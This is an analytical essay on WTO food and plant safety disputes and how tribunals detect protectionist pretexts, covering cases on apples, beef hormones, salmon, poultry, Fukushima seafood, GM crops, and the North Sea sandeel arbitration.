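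The WTO Appellate Body held that insufficient evidence triggers Article 5.7, not uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, in numbers or in words. Scientists can be unsure about many details of a disease and still know enough to estimate how likely it is to arrive on an apple.

The Appellate Body said that Article 5.7 can apply even after much research, if that research has produced no reliable or conclusive results. Japan lost this point because the research on apples was reliable, including on the questions Japan had raised.

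The distinction stops a government from keeping a restriction just because some question remains unanswered. It protects much less against pretexts when a danger is new, because a government acting in bad faith can then truthfully say that nobody knows enough to assess the danger.

### A risk assessment with one possible answer

Japan had also written a risk assessment, a pest risk analysis dated 1999, about five years after the rules took effect. It discussed all the plants and materials that might carry fire blight and reached one conclusion for the whole group. But the risk varies greatly among them, and young nursery trees are far more dangerous than fruit. The hormones case had established that an assessment must address the specific risk, so Japan had to evaluate apples separately.

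Japan argued that this was a matter of method, and that the treaty leaves method to governments. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that a government may organise its assessment around either a disease or a product, but said that it must still estimate how likely the disease is to arrive by each possible route. The panel had found that Japan discussed whether apples could bring in fire blight but never properly evaluated how likely this was.

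The assessment had another fault that bears more directly on motive. An assessor must also consider other measures the government might apply, but Japan admitted at the appeal hearing that it had considered only the rules already in place. It did not ask whether some of the ten requirements would have been enough without the others. Dr Hale thought the assessment's outcome appeared to have been decided in advance. Dr Smith said the assessment was mainly concerned with showing that each existing requirement was effective in some respect, and so concluding that Japan should apply them all.

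The Appellate Body upheld the panel's findings on both faults. It added that preconceived views about the right measure should not distort an assessment, and that an assessment should not become a way to justify a decision already made.

In the hormones case, the Appellate Body allowed a government to rely on an assessment that it did not have when it acted. The apples ruling does not reverse this, but it lets tribunals catch some assessments written to justify an existing measure, by checking whether the assessment covers any alternatives. This requires no evidence about what officials were thinking, since the omission is visible in the document. However, a government can easily get around the check by adding a chapter on alternatives and rejecting each of them.

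### New rules and new studies

Japan had until 30 June 2004 to comply, and it issued revised rules that day. The United States thought they were still too strict. It asked for permission to retaliate and for a compliance panel, and the two governments put the retaliation request on hold until the panel reported.

According to the WTO's *Japan* compliance report (2005), the new rules reduced the buffer zone from 500 metres to about ten and the inspections from three a year to one. Japan also stopped requiring the disinfection of harvesting containers and allowed orchards to contain other plants that could catch fire blight. It still accepted apples only from disease-free orchards in Washington and Oregon, and still required chlorine treatment of the fruit and the packing facility.

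The cut from 500 metres to ten makes it hard to believe that Japan ever needed the original distance. But a government that accepts a ruling in good faith will also make large changes, so the cut does not show why Japan chose 500 metres.

Japan supported the new rules with four new studies that addressed the weak points in its earlier case. Azegami and others used bacteria genetically modified to glow to study how fire blight invades and colonises a ripe apple. Tsukamoto and others placed bacteria on apple stalks to see how often the fruit became infected and whether the bacteria survived cold storage. A second study by Tsukamoto's group tested whether flies could carry the disease from infected ripe apples to plants. Kimura and others estimated the probability that fruit would spread bacterial diseases over long distances.

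Laboratory work of this kind can show that an event is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens in an orchard or on a rubbish heap. The experts had already noted in the first case that researchers often gave apples large artificial doses of bacteria. Those apples may behave very differently from apples picked from healthy trees.

The compliance panel ruled against Japan again in June 2005. Japan rewrote its rules once more that August, and the two governments settled the dispute.

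### Whether "negligible" settles the matter

Neven and Weiler, an economist and a lawyer, reviewed the 2003 rulings in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples: One Bad Apple?* They think the panel may have taken over a decision that belonged to Japan, because it never asked what level of protection Japan had chosen. Instead, it estimated the danger from the apples, found it very small, and concluded that the rules went too far.

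They also object to the word "negligible", because it can combine a probability with a judgment about whether that probability matters. They imagine an expert from Switzerland, which has plenty of wildflowers, calling a one-in-ten-million risk to some species negligible. The same probability might seem worth worrying about in a country where that species is the only one of its kind.

A rough calculation shows how much the word can obscure. The figures are illustrative, except for Dr Hayward's upper limit of one in a million, which comes from the dispute. Suppose that an outbreak would cost Japan $1 billion, that Japan imports ten million apples a year, and that at most one outbreak can occur each year. The expected loss is the probability of an outbreak multiplied by its cost.

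| Assumed probability | Chance of an outbreak in a year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million for each year of trade | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One in a million for each apple | Almost certain | About $1 billion |
| One in ten billion for each apple | About 1 in 1,000 | About $1 million |

It is unclear from the panel's findings whether Dr Hayward's range applies to an apple, a shipment or a year of trade. If it applies to a year, almost no precaution would be worth its cost. If it applies to each apple, a probability at the top of the range would be disastrous, though a probability that high is hard to reconcile with the large trade in apples to countries that have remained free of fire blight. At one in ten billion per apple, some cheap precautions would make sense. A cautious government might also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster.

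So Neven and Weiler are right that a tiny probability does not settle the matter by itself. But the panel's better reason for rejecting the buffer zone was that the zone did nothing measurable to keep bacteria off apples. Even a government that wants zero risk gains nothing from a requirement that does not reduce the risk. Neven and Weiler's objection is stronger against the panel's general conclusion that ten requirements were too many for so small a danger.

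They raise a similar doubt about Article 5.7. Scientists had good evidence on whether bacteria move from an apple to a tree, but they could not explain how fire blight had crossed the oceans. Neven and Weiler ask why the panel framed the question around the apple, where evidence was plentiful, when a reasonable government might have focused on how the disease spread overseas. The experts answered that infected planting material was a more likely explanation than apples, but they were inferring this, since nobody had traced the actual route.

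They propose that panels press each government to state, at least in words, the level of risk it is trying to achieve. If a government cannot do so, its risk assessment was probably deficient. A stated level also makes the government easier to test, because a panel can compare that level with the risks the government accepts elsewhere.

Neven and Weiler also explain how a government can set rules that are too strict on imports without wishing to protect local producers. Safety rules cost producers money, and a government that weighs costs against benefits will count its own producers' losses but not those of foreigners. It will therefore tend to demand more safety from goods that only foreigners make. Japan required buffer zones and inspections in American orchards, so it had little reason to consider their cost.

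They would have panels examine a rule more strictly when it appears to protect domestic producers. They admit this is awkward because, if two countries had the same apple rules, the one that grows many apples would face the stricter test even though fire blight would also do it more damage. Japan's substantial apple industry gave it both a possible motive for keeping American fruit out and a good reason to fear the disease.

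## Evidence from inconsistent treatment: beef, salmon and poultry

A government that fears a disease should care little about which product carries it. If it bans one product and admits another that is just as dangerous, its trading partners can reasonably suspect the ban has some other purpose. The United States did not pursue this argument against Japan's apple rules, but complainants used it in three other disputes. It failed against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef but succeeded against Australia's ban on fresh salmon and India's ban on poultry.

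### What a complainant has to prove

In EC–Hormones, the WTO Appellate Body held that a complainant must prove three elements to establish a breach of Article 5.5, so inconsistency alone is not enough. The situations must be comparable, the levels of protection must differ in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way, and the difference must result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Situations are comparable if they have something relevant in common, such as the same drug or the same disease. The Appellate Body considered the third element the most important. It said that an unjustified difference may be a "warning" signal that a safety measure is a disguised restriction. But the difference is only indirect proof, and the panel must still examine the measure itself.

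Europe had given the panel a good reason for this caution. It authorised between 10,000 and 15,000 veterinary substances, and the complainants had found fault with its treatment of one or two. A government that regulates a great deal will nearly always be inconsistent somewhere. If regulators with no wish to protect domestic producers made one unjustifiable exception for every thousand substances, a complainant's lawyers would still have 10 to 15 exceptions to find.

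Complainants can also rely on Article 2.3, which separately prohibits unjustifiable discrimination between countries and disguised restrictions. A complainant who proves such discrimination does not also have to prove a disguised restriction.

### Hormones in beef and carbadox in pig feed

The hormones panel compared Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef with several things Europe allowed, including foods that naturally contain hormones. Eggs and broccoli contain more hormones than treated beef, yet Europe set no limit on hormones in either. The WTO Appellate Body thought this comparison absurd, because a government could end the difference in treatment only by interfering massively with nature and with what people eat.

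Europe also let vets give cattle the natural hormones for medical treatment and breeding. The Appellate Body found that, on balance, allowing these uses while banning the same hormones for growth was justifiable. Vets treated individual sick animals occasionally, and whole herds at most once a year for breeding, whereas farmers who used hormones for growth gave them to whole herds for most of the animals' lives. European law also required a vet to give or supervise each treatment, identify the animal and record the details.

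The comparison with pig feed was much harder for Europe to answer. European farmers could mix two antimicrobial drugs, carbadox and olaquindox, into the feed of piglets up to four months old, and Europe set no limit on residues in the pork. Carbadox is a known carcinogen that damages DNA.

On appeal, Europe gave six reasons for treating the drugs differently. It said that carbadox and olaquindox were not hormones, that they promoted growth only indirectly by suppressing gut bacteria, and that piglets absorbed so little that practically none remained in the pork. It added that no other drug had the same therapeutic effect. It also said farmers were unlikely to misuse the drugs, because makers sold them ready-mixed in feed and they promoted growth only in young piglets, for which the law set a withdrawal period of at least 28 days.

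The panel had already rejected these reasons, mostly on its experts' advice. It found that manufacturers also sold the hormones in fixed doses, that the antibiotic oxytetracycline could replace carbadox, and that any drug given to an animal leaves at least a trace in its meat. Carbadox could also harm the people who handled the feed.

Europe's position on misuse was especially awkward. It trusted pig farmers to observe a withdrawal period, but defended the beef ban partly by arguing that cattle farmers might not. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the difference in treatment between the beef hormones and the pig drugs was unjustifiable.

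### Why the comparison did not prove protectionism

The panel had concluded that the difference also resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It relied on six factors, three of which concerned the measures themselves: Europe tolerated no residues of the hormones but unlimited residues of carbadox, it had no plausible explanation for the difference, and an import ban necessarily restricts trade.

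The other three concerned Europe's economic interests. Official documents listed economic aims for the ban alongside health, including reducing the beef surplus and treating domestic producers better. Before the ban, European farmers gave growth hormones to a much smaller share of their cattle than American and Canadian farmers did. Finally, Europe had too much beef but wanted to compete internationally in pork, so it had an economic reason to ban a growth promoter for cattle and allow one for pigs.

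The panel had borrowed part of its reasoning from a dispute over Japanese liquor taxes, in which the WTO Appellate Body said that a large enough gap between two tax rates could itself show protection. The Appellate Body refused to apply this idea to health measures. A gap between tax rates shows how heavily a government favours one product over another, but safety rules may differ only because officials have not yet dealt with the second product.

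The Appellate Body also read the history of the ban differently. The documents showed deep public anxiety about studies linking hormones to cancer and about scandals over smuggled and black-market veterinary drugs. This suggests that European ministers might well have banned the hormones even if no farmer had stood to gain. Europe added that nobody had suggested its beef producers had lobbied for the import ban.

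The economic aims also had an innocent explanation. Four or five member states allowed certain hormones for growth and the others prohibited them, which distorted competition and obstructed trade in beef within Europe. The European Communities had a mandate to create a common market, so they had to adopt a single rule. A smaller beef surplus would also help foreign farmers who did not use hormones. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding, concluding that neither the structure of the European directives nor the complainants' evidence supported it.

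However, Europe could also have created a single market by permitting the hormones in every member state, so the need for a common rule does not explain why it chose a ban. The public anxiety is therefore better evidence that Europe was sincere than the need for a common rule is.

### When a ban also binds local producers

Europe also argued that it could not have designed the ban simply to protect its own farmers from American ones, because it had forbidden European farmers to use the same hormones. The Appellate Body noted that this prohibition also prevented them from exporting treated meat.

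A trade restriction is less suspect when it also applies to the country's own producers, because the government is then imposing costs on people who can vote against it. But the same rule can cost one side far more than the other. Suppose that 20% of domestic cattle and 80% of foreign cattle receive hormones, and that giving them up costs a farmer $50 per treated animal. A ban then costs domestic farmers an average of $10 per animal in their herds and foreign farmers $40. Domestic farmers would dislike the added cost, but the ban gives them an advantage of $30 per animal over their foreign competitors.

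These figures are invented, but the panel found a real difference of this kind between European and North American herds. Europe answered that the difference existed only because the United States and Canada had long allowed the practice. That may explain the difference, but the ban still hurt North American producers more.

The beef surplus weakens the argument further. When farmers produce more than they can sell, a rule that makes all of them produce a little less can raise prices and leave them better off as a group. No farmer would give up hormones alone, because competitors would keep using them, but all of them might welcome a ban.

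A tribunal should therefore ask whether a rule applies to both local and foreign producers, and how much it costs each. The Appellate Body did not compare these costs. Europe's ban did at least impose a cost on local farmers, since some member states had allowed growth hormones until then.

### Australia's ban on fresh salmon

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon in 1975 to keep fish diseases out of its waters. None of the 24 diseases it later listed was a concern for human health. According to the WTO's *Australia* panel report (June 1998), the ban was originally meant mainly to protect the trout that Australians caught for sport, though Australia also had a possible future salmon industry in mind. Commercial production of Atlantic salmon began in Tasmania only in 1986–87, with about 20 tons, and reached 6,192 tons by 1994–95. The ban cannot have begun as protection for existing salmon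 farmers, but by the time Canada challenged it, some farmers benefited from it.

Canada wanted to sell fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to Australia. In May 1995 Australian officials produced a draft risk assessment of adult Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, which made up more than half of Canada's exports of uncooked salmon. They recommended admitting the fish, under certain conditions, if the heads, gills and guts had been removed. But in the final version, in December 1996, they recommended keeping the ban.

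Australia did admit other fish that could carry some of the same diseases. Importers could bring in whole frozen herring for bait, apparently without specific health controls. They could also bring in live ornamental fish after an inspection and, for freshwater species, at least 14 days in quarantine. Almost 59 million ornamental fish entered Australia between 1988 and 1995.

Bait and live fish looked more dangerous than salmon sold for food. A disease in a gutted salmon could start an outbreak only if it survived processing and perhaps cooking, and then reached a river or the sea, whereas bait goes straight into the water. Dr Winton, one of the experts advising the panel, ranked live fish as probably the greatest risk, followed by bait and then ocean-caught salmon. Another expert, Dr Rodgers, said that furunculosis, a serious disease of salmon and trout, had entered Australia with imported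 goldfish.

The bacterium that causes furunculosis was among those that worried Australia most. It was known to occur in bait herring and ornamental fish, but nobody had reported it in ocean-caught Pacific salmon. Only five of the 24 diseases Australia listed had been found in those salmon. In 1995 an Australian government working party had called the distinction between salmon and other fish arbitrary and recommended abandoning it. Australia replied that the working party's report was part of a policy review and did not represent government policy.

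Australia's better argument was that nobody could compare the risks before assessing each separately, and it had not yet assessed bait or ornamental fish. Dr Wooldridge, another of the experts, partly supported this. She thought a government should begin with the product it believed most dangerous, but said it could not be sure it had chosen correctly until it had done the assessments.

The WTO panel replied that it did not need scientific certainty. It had to weigh the available evidence, all of which suggested that bait and ornamental fish were at least as risky as the salmon. Australia had offered no contrary evidence, only a promise of future studies. If the panel had accepted Australia's argument, a government could have avoided any comparison by studying only the product it wanted to ban.

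### Warning signals and additional factors

The salmon panel listed three warning signals and three "additional factors", which it considered more substantial. The WTO's *Australia* appeal report (October 1998) reviews each of them.

| Evidence | Panel's label | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|---|
| Australia had no justification for treating salmon more strictly than bait and ornamental fish | Warning signal | Accepted |
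| The difference was large: a ban on salmon, but entry for the other fish | Warning signal | Accepted |
| The ban was not based on a proper risk assessment | Warning signal | Accepted as a strong indication |
| Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Additional factor | Rejected because it repeated the first signal |
| Officials reversed the draft recommendation without explanation | Additional factor | Accepted |
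| Australia might not control the movement of salmon products at home as strictly as it controlled imports | Additional factor | Accepted, but with little weight |

The Appellate Body decided that the five remaining pieces of evidence, taken together, showed a disguised restriction on trade. Australia had therefore breached Article 5.5 and, by implication, Article 2.3.

The evidence was weaker than a count of five makes it look. The Appellate Body rejected one factor as a repetition but accepted the size of the difference as a separate signal, although it could have treated it as part of the first. All three warning signals were also present in EC–Hormones nine months earlier. Europe had no justification for its treatment of carbadox, the gap between no residues and unlimited residues was as wide as it could be, and the beef ban lacked a proper risk assessment. In that case the Appellate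 Body held that the unjustified difference and its size were not enough, and it did not treat the missing risk assessment as a sign of disguise. Only one of its three members sat on both appeals, which may partly explain the change.

The new evidence against Australia was therefore its reversal of its draft and the doubts about its domestic controls. The Appellate Body gave those doubts little weight, so the reversal must have mattered a great deal.

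The panel suggested that "domestic pressures to protect the Australian salmon industry" might well explain the reversal. Australia objected that this was speculation and that a government has no duty to adopt a draft. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that no such duty exists, but said a panel could consider a substantial and unexplained reversal together with other evidence.

Such a reversal could also be innocent. Dr Rodgers thought the final report was more cautious than the draft because it seemed to give more weight to what scientists did not know. A senior official who sincerely considered the draft too optimistic could have made the same change. But an official with a good reason for changing the recommendation could have recorded it, and the panel found no explanation. The missing explanation made the reversal suspicious, though it is much weaker evidence than a letter from a salmon company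 requesting the change would be.

Australia revised its rules in July 1999. It admitted some uncooked salmon, mainly in consumer-ready portions, and tightened its controls on bait and ornamental fish. In February 2000 a compliance panel ruled that parts of the new salmon policy still broke Articles 5.1 and 5.6, but it rejected Canada's claims of inconsistent treatment. Australia had removed much of the evidence for those claims by treating the other fish more strictly, though it still restricted salmon more than the treaty allowed. The two governments settled in May 2000.

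### India's ban on poultry over bird flu

The compliance panel also set out a test for discrimination under Article 2.3, which a later panel used in a dispute over bird flu. *Bird Flu, the OIE, and National Regulation* explains that wild birds such as ducks and geese are the main carriers of the virus and can pass it to poultry. Highly pathogenic strains can kill most of a flock of chickens, so farmers quickly notice them. Strains of low pathogenicity may cause few symptoms, and a government usually has to test birds to find them.

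India banned various American farm products in 2007 to prevent outbreaks of avian influenza, Business Insider reported. A July 2011 order prohibited imports of ten categories of products, including poultry, from any country that reported either form of the disease to the World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE), which sets international animal health standards. The United States complained that India treated its own poultry far more leniently.

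The WTO's *India* appeal report (2015) describes two ways India treated imported poultry products more strictly than its own. India banned products from an entire country after a bird flu outbreak anywhere in it, but after an outbreak at home it restricted only products from within 10 kilometres. India also banned imports because of low-pathogenic bird flu while lacking a system that could reliably detect the disease in its own flocks.

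Under the 2000 test, the panel had to decide whether India discriminated between countries, whether the discrimination was arbitrary or unjustifiable, and whether conditions in those countries were identical or similar. India argued that conditions differed because low-pathogenic bird flu did not occur in India. If that was true, India had good reason to restrict imports without restricting its own farmers.

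The panel asked three experts about India's claim to be free of low-pathogenic bird flu. They said that India's documents did not support the claim and that its surveillance could not reliably detect the disease. One study had also found antibodies to two families of bird flu virus in Indian ducks. The panel held that India had to prove the claim because it had made it, and that it had failed to do so. The panel did not decide whether India was free of the disease.

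India argued on appeal that the OIE's rules let a country declare itself free of bird flu without an outside evaluation, so the panel should not have asked experts to check. The Appellate Body upheld the ruling against India in June 2015. The panel had also found, as quoted by Business Insider, that India applied its measures in a way that "constitutes a disguised restriction on international trade".

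Weak surveillance alone is poor evidence of a hidden motive. India has an enormous number of chickens, many of them in backyards, and testing them is expensive. But India's ban applied to countries that found and reported the disease. A country that never tested its poultry had nothing to report and could keep exporting. A government worried mainly about the virus would presumably have been at least as suspicious of countries that did not look for it.

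The 10-kilometre zone is better evidence because it shows what India considered sufficient when its own farmers bore the cost. India could have argued that it trusted its own officials to enforce a zone but could not supervise foreign officials. That might have justified inspections or stricter certificates, but hardly a ban on products from farms thousands of kilometres from an outbreak.

### How a careful government could avoid leaving this evidence

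Europe and Australia had both treated comparable dangers very differently without a good reason, and neither had a proper risk assessment. But Europe had imposed the same ban on its own farmers, while the panel doubted that Australia was as strict with salmon products at home as with imports. The records also showed that Europe's ban followed a long public controversy, whereas Australian officials had first recommended allowing imports and then changed their minds without saying why. India's case was simpler because the United States could compare how India treated the same disease in domestic and imported products.

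A government that wanted to disguise a restriction could learn from all three disputes. It could choose a rule that applies to everyone but mostly affects foreigners. It could keep economic aims out of its official documents, though keeping them out of parliamentary debates would be harder. Public fears would help its case, and producers who want protection have a reason to encourage them.

Draft assessments would need particular care, because a government could tell its scientists what conclusion it preferred before they wrote anything, or keep their drafts secret. The salmon ruling gives even sincere governments some reason to publish less, since Australia would have been in a stronger position if Canada had never seen the 1995 draft. But a government can protect itself honestly by publishing its reasons whenever it changes a recommendation. Tribunals could encourage this by giving little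 weight to a reversal that officials explained at the time.

The inconsistency is harder to hide, because anyone can read a government's rules and check whether it tolerates a similar danger elsewhere. An insincere government can remove the inconsistency by tightening the more lenient rule, but sincere governments do this too. Europe had begun reviewing carbadox and olaquindox in February 1996, before the WTO set up the hormones panel, and it withdrew its approval of both at the end of 1998. The panel took the review as a sign that Europe knew its position might be unjustified, which is a poor way to treat a government for correcting a mistake.

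Tightening the lenient rule also hurts the domestic businesses that rely on it. An Australian task force reported in 1996 that commercial bait users were extremely dependent on imports. A government that restricts bait imports to defend its salmon ban has to explain the cost to its own fishing industry, and it may decide that protecting the salmon farmers is not worth it.

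## Evidence from rejected alternatives and unexplained delay

A government that only wants to keep a disease out should accept any method that works as well as a ban and costs exporters less. If it rejects such a method, or takes years to answer an application, exporters may suspect that its real aim is to stop the trade. Exporting countries have relied on both kinds of evidence at the WTO, and a 2025 arbitration over North Sea fishing tested similar arguments under a different treaty.

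### Proving that a milder measure would work

To win under Article 5.6, the complainant has to identify a milder measure that would work. Exporters usually know whether a measure is feasible and how much trade it would allow. It is harder for them to show that it is safe enough, because that depends on conditions in the importing country and on the goal its government has set.

Canada's complaint about Australia's salmon ban shows how such a claim can fail. According to the WTO's October 1998 appeal report, the panel found that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the panel had examined Australia's heat-treatment rules instead of its ban on uncooked fish. It could not decide the point itself because the panel had not established how much protection the alternatives would give. Canada did not win an Article 5.6 claim until the compliance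 case in 2000.

A panel that has already rejected a measure's scientific basis may not consider the alternatives. According to the WTO's 2003 appeal report, the first panel on Japan's apple rules declined to rule under Article 5.6 because another finding against Japan would not have helped settle the dispute.

### New Zealand's apples

New Zealand asked Australia to admit its apples in January 1999. Australian officials finished their risk analysis in November 2006, according to the WTO's 2010 appeal report. They recommended admitting the apples under conditions meant to keep out fire blight, European canker (a fungal disease) and the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly whose larvae damage leaves. New Zealand challenged 17 of the conditions, and the two governments settled one before the panel ruled.

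Australia said it aimed to reduce the risk from pests to a very low level, but not to zero. New Zealand argued that Australia could achieve this for fire blight by importing only ripe apples with no signs of disease, the same kind of fruit that the United States had wanted to sell to Japan. For the midge, New Zealand proposed inspecting a sample of 600 apples from each consignment.

The panel found in August 2010 that the Australian analysis exaggerated the danger. For example, when officials called an event "negligible", they gave it a probability between zero and one in a million and treated every value in that range as equally likely, which makes the average one in two million. If Australia imported 100 million apples a year, an event with that probability for each apple would happen about 50 times a year. Because of such faults, the panel doubted Australia's conclusions and thought New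 Zealand's alternatives might be safe enough. It ruled that Australia's conditions for each of the three pests broke Article 5.6.

Australia appealed the findings on fire blight and the midge, and the Appellate Body reversed both. It held that doubts about Australia's analysis did not prove that the alternatives would work. Suppose that Australia would tolerate one outbreak a century, and its officials predict ten if they admit ripe, healthy-looking apples without further controls. Proving that the officials overestimated the risk shows only that the true number is below ten, and it could be five, which would still be too many.

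The panel had been reluctant to estimate the risk itself because tribunals may not replace a government's risk assessment with their own. The Appellate Body said that this limit applies under Article 5.1, where a panel reviews the government's assessment. Under Article 5.6, the panel must decide for itself whether the alternative reaches the government's level of protection. This panel had not done so, and the Appellate Body lacked the facts to decide the question itself.

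The reversal did little harm to New Zealand's case, because the Appellate Body upheld the ruling that Australia's conditions lacked a proper risk assessment. Australia reviewed the conditions and began admitting New Zealand apples in 2011, 90 years after first banning them. But an exporting country with only an Article 5.6 claim would have lost. To win, it would have needed to show how the disease might spread in Australia if growers sent only ripe, healthy-looking fruit, which is close to doing the importing country's risk assessment for it.

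An exporter can do this more easily if an international body has already worked out a safer way to trade. The United States won its Article 5.6 claim against India's poultry ban by relying on controls that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends.

### Korea's unmeasurable goal

South Korea restricted Japanese food after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and in 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. For other products, it required tests for additional radioactive substances if a first test found traces of caesium or iodine. Japan argued that Korea was discriminating against Japanese food, and that testing for caesium alone would protect consumers well enough. It did not claim that Korea lacked a risk assessment.

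Korea described its level of protection in three parts, only the last of which contains a number. It wanted radioactivity in food to stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, contamination to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and consumers to receive less than one millisievert of radiation a year from food.

Japan proposed rejecting any food with more than 100 becquerels of caesium per kilogram. By a rough calculation, this easily meets Korea's numerical limit on radiation dose. Someone who ate 60 kilograms of seafood a year, all of it at exactly 100 becquerels per kilogram, would take in 6,000 becquerels. An adult receives about 0.000013 millisieverts from each becquerel of caesium-137, so the annual dose would be about 0.08 millisieverts, less than a tenth of the limit.

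The panel accepted Japan's alternative in 2018. The Appellate Body reversed that finding in April 2019 because the panel had acknowledged all three parts of Korea's goal but had in effect tested the alternative only against the numerical limit. A fish with 99 becquerels per kilogram would pass Japan's test, but it might be more radioactive than fish from an ordinary sea, and Korea might reasonably be able to keep radioactivity lower. The Appellate Body did not decide whether Japan's alternative met the other two parts. It also reversed the panel's finding of discrimination.

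A government that wants to avoid comparison therefore benefits from a vague goal. If officials state a goal of fewer than one outbreak in a hundred years, an exporter can try to prove that inspections would achieve it. But if the goal is to keep the risk as low as reasonably achievable, the exporter has to argue about what is reasonable.

The Appellate Body had tried to prevent this in the salmon dispute. It said that a government must define its level of protection precisely enough for a tribunal to apply Article 5.6, and that if the government does not, a panel may infer the level from the measure itself. But a complete ban suggests that the government wants almost no risk, and few alternatives can reduce risk that far.

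Vagueness is weak evidence of a pretext, however, because sincere regulators often use vague goals. Radiation safety experts have long aimed to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", since they generally assume that even small doses carry some risk. The evidence would be stronger if a government held imports to a vague, strict goal but accepted a fixed limit for its own producers.

Article 5.6 also does not depend on why officials rejected an alternative. A government can break it without having heard of the better option. Another government might reject an option purely to please its farmers and still win the dispute, if the option later turns out to be slightly less safe than a ban. The reasons officials gave at the time are probably better evidence of motive than the legal test.

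### When a delay becomes unlawful

New Zealand also claimed undue delay under Annex C, because Australia had taken almost eight years to deal with New Zealand's apples. The panel refused to consider this claim, which it thought fell outside the case. The Appellate Body disagreed but still ruled against New Zealand because it had challenged Australia's conditions on apples, not the procedure that produced them, and had not shown that the conditions themselves caused any delay.

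The Appellate Body explained that a delay is undue if the time taken is unwarranted, excessive, disproportionate or unjustifiable, and that a tribunal has to examine the reasons for it in each case. Eight months might be too long for a routine inspection, even though eight years might be reasonable for a poorly understood disease.

### Europe's stalled approvals of genetically modified crops

The main ruling on undue delay came in EC–Biotech, a case about genetically modified crops that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought against Europe in 2003. European law allowed companies to sell these crops only after a joint approval procedure. A company applied to one member state, whose regulator assessed the crop. If another member state objected, the European Commission, the Union's executive, consulted a European scientific committee and drafted a decision. National representatives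 then voted on the draft. If too few supported it, the draft went to ministers, and if they failed to act, the Commission could adopt it alone.

Europe approved no new crops under this procedure between October 1998 and the start of the panel case in August 2003. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until Europe adopted rules for labelling and tracing the crops. A draft approval needed 62 of the 87 votes among ministers, and these countries had 30, enough to block it at that stage. They could not legally stop the Commission from adopting a decision afterwards, but the Commission stopped putting drafts to the vote.

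Europe denied that there was a moratorium, and no law or formal decision had created one. The panel inferred that one existed from the five governments' declaration, public statements by European officials and the history of the individual applications. In its 2006 report, the panel found that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and that Europe had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications the complainants listed.

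Europe argued that it needed to wait for better legislation and that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to check whether a product is safe. But it held that gaps in the existing law did not justify the delays, and that scientific uncertainty did not in itself excuse a failure to decide. Europe could have refused an application, approved it with conditions, or, if the evidence was insufficient, made a temporary decision under Article 5.7.

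Delay was still easier to defend than a ban. The panel found that the decision to delay approvals was not itself an SPS measure, so Europe did not need a risk assessment for it. The ruling also required Europe only to finish its procedures, not to approve anything.

The complainants also challenged nine bans on crops that Europe had already approved. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed them under a clause that let a member state temporarily restrict an approved product if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. The European scientific committees had cleared these crops before approval. They later examined the governments' reasons for the bans and saw no cause to change their conclusions.

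The panel ruled against all nine bans. The documents the governments relied on were not risk assessments, and the committees' favourable assessments did not support a ban. The argument under Article 5.7 also failed, because those assessments showed there was enough evidence to assess the risk.

### Why this is the closest precedent for a joint body

In most food and plant health disputes, one country's officials disagree with another's. In EC–Biotech, member states obstructed their own union and rejected the findings of scientific committees that advised all of them. Those committees made the national bans much easier to challenge, because a government could not plausibly say that nobody knew enough to assess the risk when its own union had just assessed it.

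The moratorium was harder to challenge because the five governments did not have to claim that any particular crop was dangerous. They used their votes to obtain the labelling and tracing rules they wanted. Europe adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, two years before the panel ruled.

The governments may well have been sincere. Many Europeans distrusted food regulators after the "mad cow" crisis, and wanting consumers to know what they are buying is a legitimate aim. But labels do not make a crop safer to eat, so the governments were at least partly withholding safety approvals to get something else. A member of a joint AI lab could likewise delay a safety review to win a concession, and a time limit on vetoes would at least force it to give a reason.

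The other members did not reliably stop the obstruction either. In 2005 the Commission proposed that governments lift most of the national bans, and ministers voted the proposals down by a large majority. Some presumably agreed with the bans, while others may have wanted to keep the option of imposing their own. The matter came before a tribunal only because three countries outside the Union brought it there.

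In 2015 the European Union let its members restrict the growing of approved genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without claiming that the crops were dangerous. More than half of the member states soon used this option for all or part of their territory. This suggests that some of the earlier safety claims may have hidden broader objections, and that governments need a pretext less when they can object openly. However, the 2015 rules do not apply to imports.

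Canada settled its case in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 but agreed to put the request on hold. It has continued to complain about slow approvals, and its case still appears to be open in 2026.

### The North Sea sandeel arbitration

Sandeels are small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat. Danish and other vessels catch them for fishmeal and oil. The UK and the EU manage the stock jointly under their post-Brexit treaty, the 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement. In March 2024 the UK banned sandeel fishing in the English part of the North Sea and in all Scottish waters, mainly to help seabirds. The EU challenged the ban, which led to the first full hearing under the treaty's dispute procedure, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025).

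The treaty requires fishing restrictions to be based on the "best available scientific advice", and both sides used SPS rulings to argue about what that phrase requires. The EU filed the Appellate Body's report on Japan's apple rules, and the UK filed the one on Australia's salmon rules. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), three arbitrators held that there must be a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the advice, a test that both sides accepted and that is familiar from the SPS cases.

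The closure of English waters relied partly on a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. British scientists estimated that closing all UK waters would increase the total weight of seabirds by 7% in about ten years. The EU argued that the model used poor data on fishing and ignored where the birds feed. The tribunal agreed that 7% was probably too high and that the data had some flaws. But it considered the model, together with a review of the scientific literature, the best advice the UK could reasonably have obtained. It rejected the EU's claim for both English and Scottish waters.

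The tribunal also made it harder for a government to benefit from ignorance. It held that "available" advice includes advice that a government could reasonably have obtained, even if nobody had yet written it. The UK itself accepted that a government cannot invoke precaution in good faith if it chose not to seek information that was readily available. This would help to expose a government that avoids commissioning a study because it expects an unwelcome result.

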